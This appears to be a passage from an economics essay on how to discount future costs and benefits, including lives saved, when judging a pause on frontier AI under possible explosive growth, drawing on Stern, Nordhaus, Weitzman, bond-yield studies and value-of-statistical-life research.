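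But the reply depends on human labour being scarce, and an AI boom might remove that scarcity. Output would then be roughly proportional to capital, as in Dasgupta's example. With a return on capital of 30%, the optimal saving rate would be 99.7% of income under Stern's parameters and 47.5% under Nordhaus's. Stern's η is therefore harder to defend in an economy where machines can replace human labour than it was in the climate debate.

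### Weitzman's doubts

Martin Weitzman of Harvard was also sceptical of Stern's formal analysis. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he objected that its conclusions came mainly from a very low discount rate. His own rough choice was 2% for ρ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 6%. At that rate, a loss a hundred years away is worth about a hundred times less than at Stern's 1.4%.

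Weitzman did not consider 6% settled, because he thought economists knew much less about the right rate than either side assumed. In his account, the rate depends on whether climate damage rises and falls with the economy. If it does, preventing damage pays off mainly in good times, as shares do, and the planner should use about 7%, the historical return on shares. If damage is unrelated to the state of the economy, the planner should use the return on safe bonds, about 1%. With half the damage of each kind, the average discount factor over a century is (e^(-7) + e^(-1))/2, or 0.18, which gives an effective rate of 1.7%. This is close to Stern's figure, though Weitzman's reasoning was different.

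Martin Weitzman concluded that Stern might be right for the wrong reason. He thought the better argument for early action was insurance against a small chance of catastrophe, which nobody could estimate well. That argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because there is no long record of measurements to constrain estimates of the risk.

### Where experts and governments have settled

Expert opinion has since moved to between Stern and Nordhaus, though closer to Stern. When Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 economists for a paper published in 2001, the median rate they proposed for climate policy was 3% and the mean was 4%, with answers from −3% to 27%. In the later survey by Drupp and colleagues, the median was 2% and the mean 2.3%, with answers from 0% to 10%. About 92% of the experts said they would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% is within that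 range, while Nordhaus's 4.5% is well above it.

Drupp and colleagues also asked the experts how much weight governments should give to fairness towards later generations and how much to forecasts of market returns. The experts put more weight on fairness, but most thought both should count. Drupp and colleagues rejected the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of a broad consensus for a near-zero ρ, because the experts' answers varied too much.

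The agreement on 2% gives little guidance for a boom. The survey asked economists for a single global rate over more than a hundred years, along with a growth forecast. An economist who recommended 2% while expecting ordinary growth might have recommended a very different rate for 10% growth.

In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that tells other US agencies how to analyse regulations, set a standard discount rate of 2%. Its 2003 guidance had used 3%, based on government bond yields, and 7%, the average return on private capital before tax. The new rate also came from bond yields, which had fallen since 2003, so it was a descriptive rate, although it was much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revoke the new guidance and bring back the 2003 version. A $1 trillion loss in thirty years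 is worth about $410 billion today at 3% and about $120 billion at 7%, so the choice between the official rates alone can decide whether a rule passes.

Britain has used the prescriptive approach since 2003, when HM Treasury stopped basing its discount rate on private-sector returns. The rate is 3.5%, falling to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. It includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, which combines extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If the full point covered extinction alone, the arithmetic of Stern's team would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

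Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but reinterpreting it as an allowance for the risk that a project's benefits come mainly when the economy is doing well anyway. Added to a safe rate of 2%, it gives 3% for ordinary projects. For projects whose benefits come in disasters, such as pandemic preparation, they recommended subtracting 0.5 percentage points from the safe rate, which gives 1.5%. The Treasury has announced that it will cut the main rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to WDEZ, and will give full details in the budget on 28 October 2026.

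The right discount rate for an AI pause depends on what the pause prevents, so it does not fit neatly into either of their categories. If it prevents a disaster that would leave people poor, it resembles pandemic preparation and should be discounted at the low rate. If it prevents financial losses that would occur only in a boom, its benefits come when people are already rich, and even 3% is too low.

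Official rates also assume that growth will stay slow. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expected British consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to review its rate every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change materially, as they would in an AI boom. With their parameters, ρ = 0.5% and η = 1.25, growth of 10% a year would give a rate of 13% before any adjustment for risk.

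### From climate change to an AI boom

Nordhaus's test of different parameters that fit the same interest rate matters more for AI than it did for the climate. The table compares Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters with the two pairs Nordhaus used to match a 4% return. The last column gives the value today of preventing a $1 trillion loss in twenty years if consumption grows at 10%.

| Parameters | r at 1.3% growth | r at 2% growth | r at 10% growth | $1 trillion in 20 years at 10% growth |
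|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern: ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 10.1% | $133 billion |
| ρ = 2.7%, η = 1 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 12.7% | $79 billion |
| Nordhaus: ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 21.5% | $14 billion |
| ρ = 0.1%, η = 3 | 4.0% | 6.1% | 30.1% | $2.4 billion |

At 1.3% growth, the bottom three rows are almost impossible to tell apart, so decades of ordinary interest rates cannot show which is right. At 10% growth, their present values differ by a factor of more than thirty. A planner who takes the descriptive approach and has data only from slow-growing economies therefore has very little idea what rate to use in a boom.

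Faster growth also makes η account for more of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. At 2% growth, their rates are 3.4 percentage points apart, and ρ accounts for 1.4 of those points, or two-fifths. At 10% growth, the rates are 11.4 points apart, and ρ still accounts for only 1.4. Replacing Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's would reduce the $133 billion in the table to $100 billion, while replacing only his η would reduce it to $18 billion.

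The shorter horizon makes ρ matter even less. Raising ρ from 0.1% to 1.5% cuts a present value by a factor of four over a hundred years, but by only about a quarter over twenty. Much of the climate debate was about how to treat people who would live a century or more from now, whereas the argument over money losses in the 2040s is mostly about how much a dollar is worth to people several times richer than people today.

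Growth affects the discount rate more than either parameter does. Stern's parameters give a rate of 10.1% at 10% growth, nearly double the 5.5% that Nordhaus used. Stern's rate reaches 5.5% when growth is 5.4%, so someone with Stern's ethics who expects AI to push growth above that should discount money more steeply than Nordhaus proposed for the climate. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5% if AI progresses rapidly. At that growth rate, Stern's parameters give 3.6% and Nordhaus's give 8.5%.

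All these figures take the growth of consumption as given. Nordhaus's followers might prefer to take the return on capital as given, arguing that technology determines it. If AI raised the return to 30% and people saved optimally, both planners would discount at 30%, but Stern's planner would want consumption to grow by almost 30% a year and Nordhaus's by about 14%. In practice, the economy follows neither plan, so an analyst has to forecast the growth of consumption and the return on capital separately and check whether the two are consistent.

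Nordhaus's opportunity-cost argument becomes stronger in a boom, at least for financial losses. If capital earned 21.5% a year, compounded continuously, $1 billion invested today would grow to about $74 billion in twenty years. A government that expected such returns could let AI cause considerable financial damage and still compensate the losers generously, if it kept enough of the gains and paid them out. But compensation can't help people who have died, and growth reduces the value placed on their lives much less than it reduces the value of money, so ρ again determines how much their deaths count.

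## Do market interest rates already reflect an AI boom?

A planner who takes the descriptive approach sets the discount rate from the returns that savers accept, so the rate reflects those savers' expectations about growth. If investors were confident that AI would soon make people many times richer, long-term interest rates should already be high, and the planner would not need a separate growth forecast. If investors don't expect a boom, the market rate is the right discount rate only for a world without one.

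The relevant interest rates are real rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields show real rates directly for periods of up to thirty years. Share prices are a worse gauge because AI could raise company profits, raise the rate at which investors discount those profits, or cause a catastrophe that kills shareholders, and the combined effect could raise or lower prices.

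### Savers who expect to be rich, or dead

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2050 has little reason to save for 2050 and good reason to borrow against that future income. If many people think this way, they want to borrow more than others want to lend, and the real interest rate rises until the two amounts match. Someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by 2050 also has little reason to save. Expecting either a boom or extinction should therefore raise long-term rates. A high rate would not show which one investors expected, but a low rate would be evidence that they expected neither.

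Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when the essay appeared, so Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Suppose there is a chance p that, by the time a bond repays, everyone is dead or people are so rich that an extra dollar adds almost nothing to their wellbeing. That chance reduces the bond's value to a saver today by a fraction p, so its yield has to rise by −ln(1 − p)/t, where t is the number of years to repayment.

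| Chance of either outcome by the repayment date | Rise in the 10-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low yields are strong evidence against a confident forecast of an AI boom or extinction in the near term. Investors who saw a 50% chance of either within ten years would demand about seven percentage points more yield than usual on a ten-year bond. But a 10% chance within thirty years adds less than half a percentage point to the thirty-year yield, and bond yields move by that much for many other reasons. Low rates are therefore compatible with a probability of disaster that most people would find alarming.

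### Does expected growth really raise interest rates?

Economists had not found a clear link between growth and real interest rates, and several studies found a weak or even negative one. Chow and his co-authors thought poor measurement was to blame. Most earlier studies subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, often a backward-looking one, from the yields on ordinary bonds. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic paper that grew out of the essay, uses two other ways of measuring real rates.

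In one test, they compared the real yield on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada at the end of each year with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields came before faster growth. They acknowledge that these are only correlations and that the data points overlap. The US data start in 1999, so a 20-year comparison that ends in 2022 has at most four starting years. They therefore also tested whether real yields rose when professional forecasters raised their long-term growth forecasts, and whether yields responded to bursts of valuable patents, which shift growth prospects for reasons largely unrelated to the bond market.

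The other was to subtract expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds, using forecasts from the survey firm Consensus Economics that cover 89 countries over about 30 years. This gave similar results. According to the abstract of a December 2024 version, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher long-term growth expectations "do indeed cause higher long-term real interest rates".

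Chow and colleagues rely on earlier research for evidence that the risk of death and saving are related. Those studies cover people who face a higher risk of dying themselves. Such people may still save for their children, whereas nobody has heirs after an extinction, so the studies could understate the effect of extinction risk on saving. But people may also respond much less to a speculative danger than to an illness.

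The growth evidence is also limited because forecasts of long-term growth in the sample differ by only a few percentage points, whereas the paper defines transformative AI as growth of more than 30% a year. The data therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size in a boom.

### Why rates could stay low anyway

Investors may be wrong, and those who know better may be unable to profit from the mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a boom or extinction within thirty years values a thirty-year bond at half its price. She can borrow the bond, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. But the price will fall only if other investors adopt her view in time. If extinction comes first, she gains nothing, and if yields fall in the meantime, her losses may force her to close the position. She could instead take out a long loan at today's low rate and repay it from her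 higher future income, without anyone else having to change their mind. But banks rarely lend against income that only the borrower expects.

A different objection is that growth may not make an extra dollar less valuable. The economist Nicholas Decker, in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better and newer goods as well as more of the old ones. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI leads to goods that people very much want to buy, a dollar could be worth more in the future, so people might save more now.

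The Ramsey rule shows how strong this effect would have to be. If new goods raise the usefulness of an extra dollar by q a year at any given level of consumption, the rule becomes r = ρ + ηg − q. With ρ = 1%, η = 2 and growth of 10%, the real rate is 21% without new goods. To bring it down to 2.5%, q would have to be 18.5% a year, so that after twenty years an extra dollar would do forty times as much good as it would with today's range of goods. That seems implausibly large, though a smaller q could still offset a milder boom. If Decker is right, the correct discount rate would also be low, so the low market rate would not be a mistake.

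Andrews and Farboodi (2026) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept some of these exceptions in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper. Real yields could stay flat or fall despite a boom if the variety of goods keeps growing, if consumers are short-sighted, or if people judge their own consumption against a standard that rises with everyone else's.

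In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-founded the blog, also questioned whether AI would raise rates. He argued that most of the gains from fundamental inventions do not go to the owners of capital, noting that Gutenberg did not become a billionaire. He added that real returns have tended to fall over the centuries despite periods of high productivity growth. His first point is about the return on capital, so it does not affect the argument that people who expect to be richer save less.

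Extinction risk has a weak effect on interest rates for a different reason. A sensible saver who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction plans mainly for the 90% of cases in which she survives and has to pay her debts, so she should save only a little less. By contrast, the risk of a disaster that leaves people alive but poor lowers interest rates, because a safe bond would be very valuable after one. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. A 7% chance of such a disaster would cancel out the effect on yields of a 20% chance of a boom or extinction. Interest rates could therefore look ordinary even if investors saw a considerable chance of both very good and very bad outcomes.

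### A race for wealth before the boom

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds another reason for rates to rise. He is an economist at New York University, and his model works as follows:

1. Before transformative AI arrives, households earn wages and own capital, and productivity grows by 1.8% a year.
2. Each year there is some chance that it arrives. Maresca takes these chances either from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra or from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.
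3. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour. The income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI, in proportion to the capital they own at that moment.

Owning capital before the boom therefore gives a household a claim on future wages. Because bonds give no such claim, lenders demand a much higher interest rate on them.

| | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
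|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI income does not depend on wealth | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Future AI income is proportional to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The upper row includes only the growth effect that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe and leaves out extinction. On that basis, investors who shared either forecast would push the 30-year rate to about 6% or 7%, even with Maresca's η of only 1. The one-year rate would hardly move without the race for wealth.

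The lower row is much less secure. Households in the model save about 80% of output at first, a rate Maresca calls extreme. They all start with the same wealth and beliefs, so everyone saves more and nobody ends up with a larger share. Real households differ in both, and most have probably never thought about when transformative AI will arrive.

The model also separates the interest rate on bonds from the return on capital, which Nordhaus could treat as roughly the same. Bond rates still follow the logic of the Ramsey rule, and they are high because people who save 80% consume very little now and expect to consume far more later. But all this saving adds so many machines that the return on an extra machine falls. A planner who looked at bonds would therefore choose a higher discount rate than one who looked at the productivity of capital.

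Maresca has since shown that the opposite result is possible. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little from the boom and may lose wages, so they expect to consume less and are eager to save. A planner in such an economy could infer a discount rate near zero from the bond market and one above 20% from the stock market.

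### What happened to yields when new models came out

The economists Andrews and Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their study first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), and the dates here come from the July 2026 version. If investors took each release as a sign of a coming boom or of greater danger, real yields should have risen.

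Bond yields fell on average around the release of AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with those from 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the actual releases. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04, after a correction for testing many bonds at once), but could easily have been chance for a window of 30 days (p = 0.13). The releases came so close together, with sixteen in 2025 alone, that the windows overlap, and the study cannot fully separate one release from the next.

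They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus brought forward or pushed back their median date for general AI. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but showed no clear fall around the other 13. The pattern went in the same direction when they dropped any three releases, so its direction doesn't depend on GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The pattern also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news.

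The simplest interpretation uses the Ramsey rule to infer expected growth from yields. With η = 2, the fall in yields corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth per release, or 1.47 points over all thirty. Investors would have cut an ordinary 2% growth forecast by most of its value during three years of rapid progress in AI, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy with no scarcity, would have dropped by 2.9 points. That would mean that around the release of ChatGPT, investors saw at least a 58% chance of such an outcome within thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi find estimates of this size surprising and look for other explanations.

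Several economists have proposed reasons why interest rates could be low even if investors expect an AI boom. In Maresca's 2026 model, the investors who set the price of safe bonds fare badly in the boom. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes rich households richer, and that they save much of the gain. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post for the finance newsletter The Two Cents, question whether investors have lowered their growth expectations. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have moved around AI model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern.

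Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These studies cannot show how much growth investors expect, but they make it harder to claim that bond investors ignore AI altogether, and harder to infer investors' growth forecasts directly from yields.

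### What a market rate assumes today

Real yields have been rising, and analysts disagree about why. *What Next for r*?* (Rachel, 2025) describes a fall over half a century, followed by recent sharp increases that could mark a turning point. Rachel attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points to changes in the supply of capital and, to a lesser extent, the demand for it. A 78% chance of a boom or extinction would raise the thirty-year yield by the same amount, so other forces can easily outweigh the effect of AI.

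The investment newsletter 76research thinks the recent rise in rates may reflect optimism about long-term growth. But the bond manager PIMCO, which has a stake in the question, thinks AI may increase demand for safe assets and lower real rates in the medium term, even if it raises growth later (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*). Halperin's view seems not to have changed much. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, he discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations do not yet show up in interest rates.

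US regulators derived a 2% discount rate from bond yields in 2023. If the real yield is now 2.5%, the Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and η = 2 implies expected growth of 0.75% a year. With the values that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, it implies 1.6%. Both figures are rough, because safe bonds tend to yield less than the simple rule predicts. But no ordinary values of ρ and η make a 2.5% yield imply 10% growth.

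An analyst who uses such a rate to judge a pause is therefore assuming little or no boom. Combining that rate with a forecast of explosive growth can lead to huge errors. Suppose a pause would deprive the world of one year of the boom's benefits twenty years from now, when people would consume 403 times as much as today with 30% growth and 1.5 times as much with 2% growth. Discounted at 2.5%, the lost consumption has a present value of about 244 years of today's consumption. But if the planner computes the loss of wellbeing directly, with ρ = 1% and η = 2, it is equivalent to only about half a year of today's consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth now.

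The same mistake exaggerates the benefit of a pause that prevents a fixed money loss during the boom. If yields rose because investors feared extinction, an analyst who used those yields as discount rates would in effect be adding the extinction risk from AI to ρ.

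## Which future losses shrink when growth raises the rate, and which do not?

In a boom, how much consumption a planner treats as equal to a death or a wrecked industry can matter more than the choice of discount rate. With ρ = 1%, η = 2 and growth of 10%, a planner today could value a life saved in twenty years at $150,000 or $9.4 million, depending only on how the money value of a life changes as people get richer.

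Suppose the money value of a loss rises by ε percent whenever consumption per person rises by 1%. Economists call ε the income elasticity. By date t, the loss is worth (c_t/c_0)^ε times what the same loss would be worth today. Multiplying this by the discount factor, e^(-ρt) · (c_t/c_0)^(-η), gives e^(-ρt) · (c_t/c_0)^(ε-η). The planner can therefore take the value of the loss today and discount it at

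ρ + (η − ε)g

A fixed sum of money has an ε of zero, and a fixed share of consumption has an ε of one. The standard utility function gives a year of life an ε slightly above η, so growth does not raise the rate at which that year is discounted.

| Kind of loss | Rate to apply to its value today | At 2% growth | At 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | ρ + ηg | 5% | 21% | 61% |
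| Fixed share of consumption | ρ + (η − 1)g | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| Year of life | slightly below ρ | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The table uses ρ = 1% and η = 2. The rates for a year of life are averages over twenty years.

### Fixed sums and shares of income

A debt of $1 trillion stays the same however rich the world becomes, but few kinds of physical damage do. If a cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid for a week, the country loses roughly a week's output, which is larger in a richer country. Damage of this kind is closer to a fixed share of consumption.

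Suppose AI causes a loss of 1% of consumption twenty years from now. At 10% growth and η = 2, preventing it is worth 0.11% of today's consumption. That is 7.4 times the value of preventing a loss at that time equal to 1% of today's consumption, because consumption will be 7.4 times as high. It is still only a ninth of the value of preventing a 1% loss today. At 30% growth, preventing the future loss is worth 0.002% of today's consumption.

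With η = 1, growth cancels out of the formula for a loss that is a fixed share of consumption, as it did in Nordhaus's example of a flaw in the climate. The loss is then worth 0.82% of today's consumption at any growth rate. Whether a boom shrinks proportional losses therefore depends on the disputed value of η.

Both formulas assume a small loss. The value of preventing a large one depends on how poor it leaves people. Suppose η = 2 and a disaster in year twenty cuts everyone's consumption for one year to half of today's level. Without growth, preventing it would be worth 0.8 years of today's consumption. With growth of 10% a year, preventing it would be worth 1.5 years, because people would lose more and end up just as poor. But if the disaster instead halved the consumption of people who had become 7.4 times richer, they would still be far better off than people are now, and preventing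 it would be worth only 0.11 years.

### Why growth drops out for a life

Governments put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million, about the figure US agencies have used.

The planner can work out what a future year of life is worth today in four steps:

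1. A person alive at date t gets wellbeing u(c_t) from that year. Economists set the wellbeing of a dead person at zero, so the loss from dying is u(c_t).
2. To express this loss in consumption, the planner divides it by what one more unit of consumption would bring at that date. A year of life at date t is therefore worth u(c_t)/u′(c_t).
3. The discount factor for consumption at date t is e^(-ρt) · u′(c_t)/u′(c_0).
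4. Multiplying the two makes u′(c_t) cancel, which leaves e^(-ρt) · u(c_t)/u′(c_0).

Growth makes an extra dollar less useful at date t, which lowers the discount factor. This also makes people willing to give up more dollars for a year of life, by exactly the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The planner therefore discounts the wellbeing of being alive at ρ. The only remaining effect of growth is that a richer person enjoys being alive a little more.

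The value of a year of life depends on the utility function. CRRA utility is negative when η is above 1, so economists have to add a constant, ū, to make life better than death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) chooses ū to fit the value of a statistical life (VSL). An American aged 40 may live for another 40 years, so a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the paper's figure of $40,000 for yearly consumption per person. If today's consumption is set to 1 and η is 2, then u(c) = ū − 1/c, and ū must be 7 for a year of life today to be worth six times yearly consumption.

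Wellbeing in this model can therefore never rise above 7, which is only a sixth more than the average American has today. But the money value of a year of life has no upper limit. With η = 2, it rises roughly with the square of consumption, so people who are 7.4 times richer would pay 62 times as much for an extra year of life.

### The same life at $50 and at $9.5 million

The next table shows the value of a life saved in twenty years under different assumptions about how the VSL changes from a starting value of $10 million.

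| VSL over the twenty years | VSL in year 20 at 10% growth | Value today, 2% growth | Value today, 10% growth | Value today, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | $10 million | $3.7 million | $150,000 | $50 |
| Rises in proportion to income | $74 million | $5.5 million | $1.1 million | $20,000 |
| Follows the utility function | $625 million | $8.6 million | $9.4 million | $9.5 million |

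In the bottom row at 10% growth, pure time preference takes 18% off the original $10 million, and the higher wellbeing of richer people adds 14% to what remains. The figures treat a life as a fixed number of years, each valued at what a year is worth in year twenty. Continued growth after that could raise the result by at most 2%. The starting ratio of six also matters little. Jones later used a consumption figure of $56,000, which lowers the ratio to about 4.5 and raises the result from $9.4 million to $9.8 million. With η = 1, the three values at 10% growth are $1.1 million, $8.2 million and $10.9 million, so a life saved in twenty years can be worth more than one saved today.

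The analyst in the top row makes a serious mistake by raising the discount rate because people will be much richer, while keeping the value of a statistical life (VSL) fixed as though they were no richer. At 30% growth, an average American would consume about $16 million a year by year twenty, so a fixed VSL would value the rest of that person's life at less than eight months of spending. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, because a person would give up that much to be alive to consume it.

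In a study of a pause on frontier AI, this mistake would make the deaths that the pause prevents count for almost nothing. An analyst who expected 30% growth would refuse to spend $51 now to save a life in twenty years.

The opposite mistake is to combine a VSL from a booming economy with a discount rate from a slow one. If the planner accepted that the VSL would reach $625 million but discounted it at a market rate of 2.5%, they would value the life at $379 million today, about forty times too high. A planner who raises g in the discount rate has to use the same g when forecasting the VSL.

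### What studies of the VSL find

The cancellation depends on people's willingness to pay for safety rising quickly with income. In the utility function, the elasticity of the value of a year of life is η + 1/v, where v is that value divided by yearly consumption. When v is 6, the elasticity is 2.17 for η = 2 and 1.17 for η = 1. Most studies find lower elasticities.

Some researchers estimate the VSL by comparing wages in dangerous and safer jobs. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 such estimates from 68 studies in fourteen countries. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. Income differences seem to explain much of the gap, since the elasticity was higher among poorer populations. Most estimates in the earlier work they reviewed on rich countries fell between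 0.6 and 1.0.

Other researchers use surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05 in surveys from around the world, and 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for differences between the studies. The largest recent analysis, the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, combines both kinds of evidence, with 3,870 estimates from 276 studies and 49 countries. Its elasticity estimates run from 0.5 to 1.5, with most at or slightly above 1.

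Nearly all of this evidence compares richer and poorer people, or richer and poorer countries. A boom would make the same people richer, and few researchers have followed one population as its income grew:

- Costa and Kahn used American wages from 1940 to 1980 and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0.
- Hammitt and colleagues compared Chinese surveys from 2005 and 2016 and found an elasticity of about 3. People may also have become more worried about safety for other reasons, which would make the figure too high.
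- A study of Taiwanese wages from 1982 to 1997 found elasticities of 2 to 5. They fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 once the researchers allowed for the fact that workers choose their own mix of pay and danger.
- Alberini and Ščasný ran the same survey twice in the Czech Republic, five years apart, and found 0.77.

The OECD also tried to isolate changes within countries over time. It estimated an elasticity of about 1.6, but the uncertainty range, from −1.5 to 4.8, is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

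If a planner puts these estimates directly into ρ + (η − ε)g, the value of a life saved in a boom varies greatly. The table gives the value today of a $10 million life saved in twenty years, with ρ = 1% and growth of 10%.

| Income elasticity of the VSL | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.0 million | $1.8 million | $0.4 million |
| 1.0 | $8.2 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
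| 1.5 | $22 million | $13 million | $3.0 million |

However, many of these combinations make little sense. The wellbeing a person gets from a year of life is its money value multiplied by what a dollar is worth to that person. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 1/7.4² as much to someone who is 7.4 times richer. If the VSL rises only in proportion to income, the richer person would get about a seventh as much wellbeing from being alive. That contradicts the assumption that consumption makes people better off, as does any income elasticity of the VSL below η.

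An analyst who believes that the VSL rises in proportion to income should use a lower η. If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, that η is 0.83. At 10% growth, the discount rate on money would then be 9.3% instead of 21%, and a life saved in twenty years would have a present value of $11.4 million. If the VSL's income elasticity were 0.6, η would be about 0.43 today, far below nearly every estimate from saving, insurance or taxes. The VSL studies are better evidence against η = 2 than against the cancellation, which holds for any η as long as the planner uses the same utility function throughout.

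A planner could still defend combining an η of 2 with an elasticity of 1 by treating η as a judgment about fairness rather than a fact about wellbeing. On this view, society should give less weight to whatever richer people are willing to pay for, including their own safety. But the same rule would then apply between countries today. With an elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman calculate a VSL of $45,000 for Burundi, against $9.6 million for the United States. A planner with an η of 2 would count one death in Burundi as heavily as 213 deaths in the United States. With an η of 1, deaths in the two countries would count equally, and deaths today and in a boom would differ only by ρ. Most people who think lives matter equally would find η = 1 the more natural choice here.

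No study can show what happens to the VSL when people become many times richer than today's Americans. The countries in Viscusi and Masterman's sample range from about $1,400 to $85,000 in income per person, and everyone in a boom would soon be above that range. Jones's utility function is less reliable at low levels of consumption. It rates living on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, as worse than being dead, although billions of people live on less and want to go on living. The function is more trustworthy for valuing lives in a boom, when wellbeing is close to its upper limit, than lives after a collapse.

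### How governments discount health

The British government already leaves the growth term out when it discounts health benefits, using a rate of 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%. At 1.5%, a life saved in twenty years counts for 74% of a life saved today, compared with 50% at 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lowers the health rate to 1.286% after thirty years and 1.071% after seventy-five.

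Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the separate health rate. They want departments to convert health into money for each year and discount it at the same rate as everything else, so that every adjustment for scarcity or income appears in the benefits and the discount rate covers only time and risk. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, they say, dropping the separate rate makes no material difference, because discounting that rising value at 3.5% is much the same as discounting a constant value at 1.5%.

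At 10% growth, the two methods would be equivalent only if departments also updated their assumption that the value of health grows by 2% a year. The Treasury's parameters would then give a standard rate of 11.5%. If departments kept the 2%, a life saved in twenty years would count for about 15% as much as one saved today, compared with 74% at the present health rate. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to measure how willingness to pay for health changes with income, and regard 2% only as an acceptable default. But a separate health rate is harder to get wrong in a boom, because it does not require a growth forecast.

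Like Freeman and Groom, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* favours raising the VSL in line with real GDP per person, using an elasticity of 1, and then applying the country's usual discount rate. This works well enough for ordinary growth, but at 10% growth and η = 2, it would discount future lives at 11% a year.

American agencies have usually assumed a lower elasticity, between 0.4 and 0.6. Masterman and Viscusi report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 0.4 as its central value in 2016, within a range of 0.08 to 1.0. Because the agencies discount at fixed official rates, a forecast of faster growth would raise their VSL without raising their discount rate. At 10% growth, a VSL with an elasticity of 0.4 grows by 4% a year. If the VSL is $10 million now, saving a life in twenty years would be worth $12.2 million today at a 3% discount rate. This is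 fairly close to the $9.4 million from the utility function, but only because the fixed discount rate roughly offsets the VSL's weak response to growth.

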